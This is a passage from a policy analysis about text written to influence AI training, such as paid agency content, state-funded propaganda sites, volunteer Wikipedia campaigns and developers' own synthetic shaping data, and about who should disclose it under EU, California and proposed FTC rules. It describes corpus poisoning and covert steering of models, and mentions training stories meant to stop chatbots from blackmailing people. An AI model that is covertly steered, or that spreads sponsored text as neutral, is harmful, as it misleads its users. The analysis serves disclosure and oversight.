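All of these methods examine text, links or a model's behaviour, but a rule about text written for training depends on the writer's intent. When the Pro-Animal Wikipedians add an accurate, sourced passage about a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens, it looks the same as if a business student had added it.

Brazilek and colleagues could identify the edits because they had the group's list and Wikipedia's revision histories. Even so, only 31 of the 115 pages had both a clearly separate passage about animal welfare and a suitable passage for comparison. On some of the others, the volunteers had inserted their material into sections on mixed subjects, and the researchers could not separate it cleanly. A training corpus contains only the finished article, so someone searching it would have no way to tell which sentences came from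 the campaign.

Technical signs of interest in AI are too common to help much in finding unlabelled text. The Hanover Institute's site had an llms.txt file for language models, but Common Crawl found 584,107 such files in its July 2026 crawl. A plugin had generated two thirds of them, and many of those sites' owners may not know they have one. Common Crawl also publishes a free guide that helps marketers stay visible in "the crawl that trains" AI systems. A business that follows the guide wants models to learn about the business, but that doesn't make its pages deceptive or show that anyone paid for praise.

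Software can make a rough guess at what a passage is for. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a company's project that labelled passages in 14.9 million documents by content, tone, key entities and purpose. A developer could use labels like these to find persuasive writing about a particular company. But an honest newspaper column is persuasive too, and the evidence that separates it from a paid imitation is usually outside the text, in a contract, an invoice or an email.

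### Who can check what

That evidence and the training corpus are usually in different hands.

| Question | Developer | Regulator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a known page in Common Crawl? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it in the training corpus? | Yes | Only with access to the corpus | Only if the corpus is open; otherwise memorization gives hints |
| Did it change the model's answers? | Sometimes, at great expense | Only with the developer's help | Only for small or open models |
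| Who paid for it? | Usually not | Yes, if it can obtain business records | Only from public filings, leaks or an admission |

Developers can run every kind of search described above, and only they know exactly which pages they used. But they don't normally see a sponsor's contracts, and they have little reason to publish what they find, since reporting propaganda in their corpus would embarrass them.

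Regulators can demand records from companies within their jurisdiction, so they are in the best position to learn who paid. Searching the corpus is harder for them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a regulator can't use a summary to look for a particular article. The developer would have to run the search or provide access to an index.

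Outsiders can now query the index of a whole monthly Common Crawl dataset from a laptop and download open corpora such as FineWeb for free. But most companies don't release their own corpora. Hugging Face points out that the pretraining data for Llama 3 and Mixtral isn't public, even though the models' weights are. A search of Common Crawl also misses pages behind a login and anything a company obtained from partners or its own crawler.

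Memorization tests let outsiders learn a little about the training data of closed models. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, repeated the Nature study's phrase-completion test on current models, using 2,000 distinctive Chinese phrases, half from state media and half from the general web. The models completed the phrases far more often than older ones had. But they had improved on both kinds, so the result doesn't show that newer corpora contain a larger share of state media. The result also concerns phrases that newspapers across a whole country had repeated. A model would be much less likely to memorize a hotel's few paid reviews.

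### Which rules could a regulator enforce?

A rule that relied on screening every page would fail. Its detector would have to identify a purpose that the text often doesn't show, and raise fewer than one false alarm in about 11,000 pages for even half of the pages it flagged to be correctly flagged. No published detector comes close. Random inspection would be no better. In the illustrative corpus, an inspector would have to examine 10,000 pages on average to come across one written for training, and would probably not recognise it.

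A rule that relied on business records looks much more workable. A regulator could require GEO agencies and other contractors to keep a list of the pages they publish for each client, then audit a sample of contracts. An auditor could open each listed page and check for the label, without needing a detector.

Common Crawl could help with these audits because it keeps dated copies of web pages. If an agency added the missing labels only after receiving a regulator's letter, an earlier copy might show the page without them. The record would have gaps, since the crawler misses many pages and can't read text that loads through JavaScript. But an agency wouldn't know in advance which of its pages the archive had saved.

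A dishonest agency could leave pages off its list. To find missing pages, the auditor could compare the list with invoices, look for copies of the listed articles on other sites and examine sites that link to them. An agency that published only rewritten articles on unconnected blogs might still escape detection unless a client or a former employee reported it. Audits would probably catch careless firms and firms with many clients more often than small, secretive ones.

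They also wouldn't reach a network like Pravda if its operators stayed abroad. The practical measure for those sites is for developers to share lists of known addresses and remove the pages and any close copies before training. This doesn't require proof of who paid, and a developer can correct a mistaken exclusion in the next model.

Unpaid writers leave no contract or invoice to audit. The Wikipedia volunteers were traceable because they kept a record of their edits and one of them helped write a paper about the campaign. If the law had required a label on such edits, that record would have been the easiest way to catch volunteers who left it off.

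## Who should have the duty to disclose: the writer, the host or the AI developer?

A paid text can pass through several parties before it reaches a chatbot's user. For example, a hotel chain pays an agency, the agency hires a blogger, a website publishes the post, and an AI developer copies it. Legislators could give any of them the duty to disclose. Agencies are the easiest to audit because they keep business records. Ideally, the responsible party would know who paid and why, be easy to find, have something to lose and be able to comply cheaply, but none of them meets all four conditions.

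| | Knows who paid and why? | Easy to find? | Can a regulator punish it? | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and agencies | Yes | Agencies usually, hidden sponsors often not | Yes, unless they are abroad | Low |
| Individual writers | Knows about the fee, but not always the purpose | Not if they use false names | Yes, but most have little money | Low for each text |
| Hosts | Rarely | Yes, if they are large | Difficult under US law | High if they must question every contributor |
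| AI developers | Only for text they commission | Yes | Yes, if they sell in the regulator's market | Moderate for a summary, very high for tracing every sponsor |

### Sponsors and agencies

Only the sponsor is certain to know both who is paying for a text and what it is for. A blogger paid to write a review may not know that it is meant to influence chatbots, and a freelancer hired by a subcontractor may not know who the client is.

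A law could address this by attaching the duty to the contract. Any agency that agreed to publish text for a client under another name would have to record the client's identity and the purpose of the work alongside its list of pages. It would also have to give the client's name to every subcontractor, so that whoever posts the text can label it. The agency and its client would write the record before publication and each keep a copy, so that neither could easily change its account later.

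A free-text field for the work's purpose would not be enough, because filers can answer vaguely, as Clock Tower X did in its FARA filing. A direct question about whether the work includes pages intended for AI systems would be harder to avoid without lying.

Agencies that sell influence over AI answers are fairly easy to find because they have to advertise to get clients. Some might rename the service "content marketing" to escape a disclosure rule. For commercial text, legislators could prevent this by making the duty depend on payment alone. A company that writes the text itself doesn't hire an agency, so the duty would have to apply to the company directly.

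A fine for each page would work badly in this market. The US maximum for a fake review is $53,088. At that rate, 100 unlabelled pages could cost an agency $5.3 million, which would ruin a small firm but is little more than Clock Tower X receives from Israel in a month. A fine of ten times the agency's fee would scale with the size of the job. If the chance of detection were at least one in ten, the average fine would at least equal the fee, so the agency could not expect to profit from hiding the work. The client should be liable too, because it might still gain more than the agency lost.

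### Wikipedia's rule on paid editing

Hosts can impose a disclosure rule without waiting for a law, and Wikipedia has had one since 2014. That June, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, amended its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose their employer or affiliation, according to The Signpost (2014), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. Eight months earlier, The Signpost had covered the exposure of Wiki-PR, a firm with a large network of secret paid editors.

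Nobody can count the paid editors who stay silent, but known cases suggest that the rule is easy to break. In 2015, Wikipedia's editors blocked 381 accounts after a single investigation into undisclosed paid editing. More recently, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a London communications firm had paid an editor to improve the pages of high-profile clients. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), says that small edits make a narrative credible because people hardly notice them, and that they are hard to undo once the information has spread.

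Wikipedia is unusually well equipped to catch such editors. It keeps every version of every article, links each edit to an account or IP address, and has thousands of volunteers who look for misconduct. Most other websites have nothing comparable. In the United States, Section 230 would also make it hard to hold websites liable for what their users post, as California found when it tried to make platforms label election deepfakes.

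Wikipedia's disclosure rule helps other editors check paid work, but even perfect compliance would do little for AI models. A paid editor can disclose the payment in the edit summary, on a user page or on a talk page, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure*. Developers who train on the text of articles normally get none of these, so the training data doesn't show that anyone was paid.

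The rule does not apply to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians in case (c), because nobody pays them. The Wikimedia Foundation tells unpaid editors that they are "absolutely fine" under it, though it warns that some of its projects have stricter policies on conflicts of interest. If a charity employed someone to make the same edits, that person would have to disclose the employer.

There are good reasons to exempt volunteers. Almost everyone who edits Wikipedia cares about something, so a duty to declare every cause would apply to birdwatchers and railway enthusiasts as well as campaigners. According to The Signpost, even the rule on payment was so broad that the foundation would have to enforce it selectively to protect well-meaning editors. A rule on motives would give the enforcer far more discretion.

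### Search engines' spam policies

Search engines affect which pages people and chatbots can find, though they don't host those pages. Google's spam policies prohibit "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users. They also prohibit "site reputation abuse", in which an outside party publishes pages on an established site to benefit from that site's ranking. Google can lower a violator's ranking or remove its pages from the results.

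The second policy targets a method that also works on chatbots. Liu and colleagues found this when they published articles on sites that chatbots already cited. If Google demotes such an article, chatbots that rely on Google's results are less likely to retrieve it.

Google also doesn't need to prove its case in court. It can infer a page's purpose from the pattern of publication and correct the ranking if it makes a mistake. But the company has its own commercial interests, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's site reputation policy unfairly demotes news publishers' pages.

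Spam policies are a poor substitute for disclosure. They don't require a page to name its sponsor, and a perfectly labeled page can still violate them. They also have little effect on training, because a demoted page stays online and Common Crawl can still copy it.

### What developers have to publish

AI developers are the easiest group to regulate. There are far fewer of them than writers or websites, and the large ones have assets and well-known addresses. The European Union and California already require them to describe their training data.

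The European Commission published its template for the EU's required summary in July 2025. A developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10 percent of the domains it crawled, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The summary must also cover licensed data, data from users and synthetic data. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to publish the summary. A developer that breaks its duties can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

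Such a list could help an investigator who already suspected a particular domain. If the Hanover Institute appeared on it, journalists would know that the developer had crawled the site. But a small site might not appear, and the list wouldn't distinguish the hotel chain's paid post from everything else on the blogger's domain. The developer also doesn't have to find out who funds the sites.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, how the data serves the system's purpose, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. xAI is challenging this law. It has no penalty of its own, so the state has to enforce it through other consumer law.

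Both laws cover synthetic data, but neither requires much detail about its purpose. The EU template focuses on which models generated the data. California requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data but lets them choose whether to describe its purpose. A company could therefore comply with both laws without telling the public that it had written thousands of stories to change its model's character.

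### What disappears between releases

Developers don't steadily disclose more as they release new models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, such as whether the developer states how it acquired the data. The criteria come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring system.

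The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The 14 entries whose developers had also released substantial training code and data averaged 16.1, and the 27 whose developers had mainly released weights averaged 5.2. Part of the gap arises because releasing code and data counted towards both the grouping and the score.

Islam and Zaman then compared each model with its predecessor. In 24 comparisons, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Developers newly met 28 criteria and stopped meeting 38. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Olmo 3 scored 17, the same as Olmo 2, but with three gains and three losses.

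These scores may not show whether a developer has named its data sources. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its sources and gave the proportion of training text from each. Later Llama reports had no equivalent list, although the Llama 3.1 report explained data processing better than the Llama 2 report did. For an investigator looking for paid text, the list of sources would be more useful than the extra detail on processing.

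Developers disclose some facts much more readily than others. Of the 41 entries, 37 met the criterion for the size of the training data, but only three met the criterion for its breakdown by subject area, and only two for its breakdown by language. Only five of the 27 open-weight entries adequately explained how the developer had acquired the data.

A lost point doesn't prove that a company concealed anything. The company may have used the same data as before without saying so, and Islam and Zaman gave credit for earlier documents only if the new ones explicitly stated that they still applied. A language model made the first assessment, and the two researchers then checked it one after the other, so the second researcher could have repeated the first's mistakes. The sample also excludes models with unpublished weights, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The results are still a good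 reason to require a complete summary for each release instead of relying on voluntary reports.

One developer's summary may also be incomplete because its model depends on other models. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the datasets, websites and models that contributed to 15 model families. It recorded 2,778 connections, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. In one case, an early version of Claude 4 had accidentally learned from text hallucinated by Claude 3 and repeated the hallucinations. Similarly, a model could learn from the researcher's AI stories in case (d) because another company had included them in a dataset. Hong and colleagues recommend extending disclosure to these earlier sources.

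### Should developers disclose their own shaping text?

AI companies also write text to influence AI training, and they can add it at whatever point in training it will have the most effect. Anthropic has said that it trained Claude on positive portrayals of AI. When it published Claude's constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of synthetic training data. OpenAI published its experiment with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, including the unimpressive results, but the experiment used a research model, so it doesn't show what went into OpenAI's commercial products.

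These disclosures are useful and go further than most outside groups have. But they are voluntary, and a company could publicise only the text that reflects well on it.

The best argument for giving developers the same disclosure duty as outside writers is that developers' text probably matters more. An outside writer's page may never be crawled, or may be removed by filtering or deduplication, whereas a developer can add hundreds of millions of tokens directly at a late stage of training. Developers also have commercial and political interests. If a company used synthetic documents to make its chatbot favour the company's position on AI regulation, this could affect users much more than a hotel's paid review would.

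However, an outside sponsor hides its identity from the developer and the user, whereas everyone who uses Claude knows that Anthropic trained it. Labelling each synthetic document would not help the public if the documents never left the company. Publishing all of them could also spoil later safety tests, since a model trained on the test scenarios might recognise them.

A summary would avoid most of these problems. For each model release, the developer could state how much text it wrote or commissioned to change the model's values or opinions, when in training it used the text, and what the text was meant to teach. It should specifically disclose any text about the company, its products or its political interests. Releasing a random sample of the text would let outsiders check the description without seeing every document.

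### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which a developer could break the law by keeping some of this information secret. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the ban on deceptive practices to companies that market AI systems. According to the FTC's announcement, the agency was following an executive order from President Trump that directed it to address state laws requiring changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

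The FTC reasons that AI companies have taught customers to expect the most accurate answer a system can give. A company may therefore be deceiving customers if it deliberately trains the system to pursue another objective and doesn't tell them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes one of the agency's examples, a developer that secretly makes its model correct "historical injustices" in the facts. The agency doesn't consider ordinary hallucinations deceptive, because they result from technical limits.

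A company could avoid liability with a clear disclosure. The further its system departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be, and a sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that earlier FTC cases on AI mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do, whereas this proposal concerns the objectives behind a product's design.

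Under this theory, stories that teach a chatbot not to blackmail people would probably need no special disclosure, since users already expect it not to, but stories that secretly teach it to promote its maker's politics might need it. The proposal wouldn't apply to a developer that unknowingly trained on reviews a hotel had paid for, because the developer hadn't chosen to steer the model.

FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) proposes to the FTC that developers tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial government, by analogy with the rules on paid endorsements. Developers can do this when a chatbot retrieves a page from a known state broadcaster, but when a claim was learned in training, they usually can't tell which documents produced the answer. Limiting the duty to material from adversarial governments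 would also exempt sites funded by friendly governments, including Israel's, although users have the same reason to want to know who funded them.

Most of the published objections concern free speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that there is no neutral chatbot for the FTC to protect. A model that has only been pretrained is not very useful, and developers have to make value judgements to turn it into an assistant. The groups compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their ideology. They also point out that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect. In its own footnotes, the FTC quotes different promises from different companies. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

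In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), Purnell and Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that enforcement would require officials to judge political content, because to find deception they would have to compare a company's stated ideology with its code and its chatbot's answers. They also compare chatbots to video games, which can promote political values without announcing them. Their enforcement argument is much stronger than this comparison, which is weak because people don't normally rely on a game for medical or financial advice.

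Other critics object for different reasons. Berin Szóka, president of the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that the FTC cannot police the objectivity of AI services, just as it cannot police that of encyclopedias or cable news, because nobody can objectively verify it. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls the agency's 1978 plan to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

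In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a system's objectives differ materially from the ones they expect. He thinks several parts of the proposal follow established law, though others don't.

The critics are right that a company shouldn't have to admit to suppressing accuracy, since that is a contested opinion about its own product. But this objection doesn't apply to every disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that a law might require companies to disclose facts such as a model's training sources or its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. One such fact would be that a company trained its model on 50,000 stories about obeying human instructions, but a claim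 that the stories made the model "ideological" would be an opinion.

The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency interprets existing law, and a court could disagree.

### Three possible rules

Legislators could combine these duties in several ways. The amounts below are illustrative.

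Under funder disclosure, anyone who pays for text published under another name would have to make sure that it begins with the sponsor's name. The duty would apply to every payment for commercial text, but to political and other noncommercial text only if the sponsor spent more than $10,000 a year and its contracts or instructions showed that it meant to influence AI systems. Agencies would keep a list of sponsored pages for five years, and a regulator would audit a sample. The agency and the client could each be fined up to ten times the agency's fee. Sponsors who showed a serious risk of reprisals could get an exemption before publishing. Unpaid writers would have no duties.

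**Funder disclosure plus developer duties.** This rule would add three duties for large AI developers. If a page carried the standard notice, the developer would have to keep the notice with the text in training or leave the page out. If the developer's chatbot cited such a page, the chatbot would have to show the sponsor's name beside the citation. For each release, the developer would have to publish a summary of its training sources and its own shaping text, including any obtained from others. The developer would be liable only for overlooking notices in the standard format, so it wouldn't have to guess who had paid for an unlabelled page. Regulators could fine it a percentage of its turnover.

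Under a **developer-only rule**, writers and sponsors would have no new duties. Developers would publish the same summaries and keep a public list of sites that government registers or court records connect to a hidden sponsor. Their chatbots would have to name the sponsor when citing one of those sites. Site owners could appeal a listing.

| Case | Funder disclosure | Funder disclosure plus developer duties | Developer duties only |
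|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hotel's paid blogger | The post names the hotel chain | The post and any chatbot citation name the chain | Usually no disclosure, because the developer doesn't know about the payment |
| (b) Government's think-tank site | Each page begins with the government's name | Each page and any chatbot citation name the government | Chatbots name the government once a register or court record does |
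| (c) Wikipedia volunteers | No duty | No label, but the developer lists Wikipedia as a source | Same as under the combined rule |
| (d) Researcher's AI stories | No duty if self-funded or on a small grant | A developer that deliberately uses the stories must disclose them and their purpose | Same as under the combined rule |

Funder disclosure would be the easiest to introduce because it extends duties that many sponsors already have. It would help people who visit the hotel blogger's page, but it wouldn't make a chatbot pass the information on. The combined rule would fill that gap when the chatbot retrieves the page. The rule's effect on training would depend on whether models can learn to discount sponsored text, which no published experiment has tested.

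The combined rule would still let developers discard every page with a notice, which would give sponsors a reason to leave the notice off. Banning developers from discarding such pages would be worse, because it would force them to train on advertising. The audits would therefore have to make sponsors expect to lose more by hiding a payment than by having their pages left out of the training data.

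Placing the duty only on developers would burden essayists and anonymous writers the least and involve the fewest companies. But it would barely cover the hotel's blogger, even though a label is easiest to justify in that case.

The public list could also help with the Pravda network, since a duty on funders may not reach its operators. If an official register or a court record identified the network's sponsor, chatbots could warn users when citing its sites. The combined rule described here requires a warning only for sites that carry the standard notice, so legislators would have to add the public list to it.
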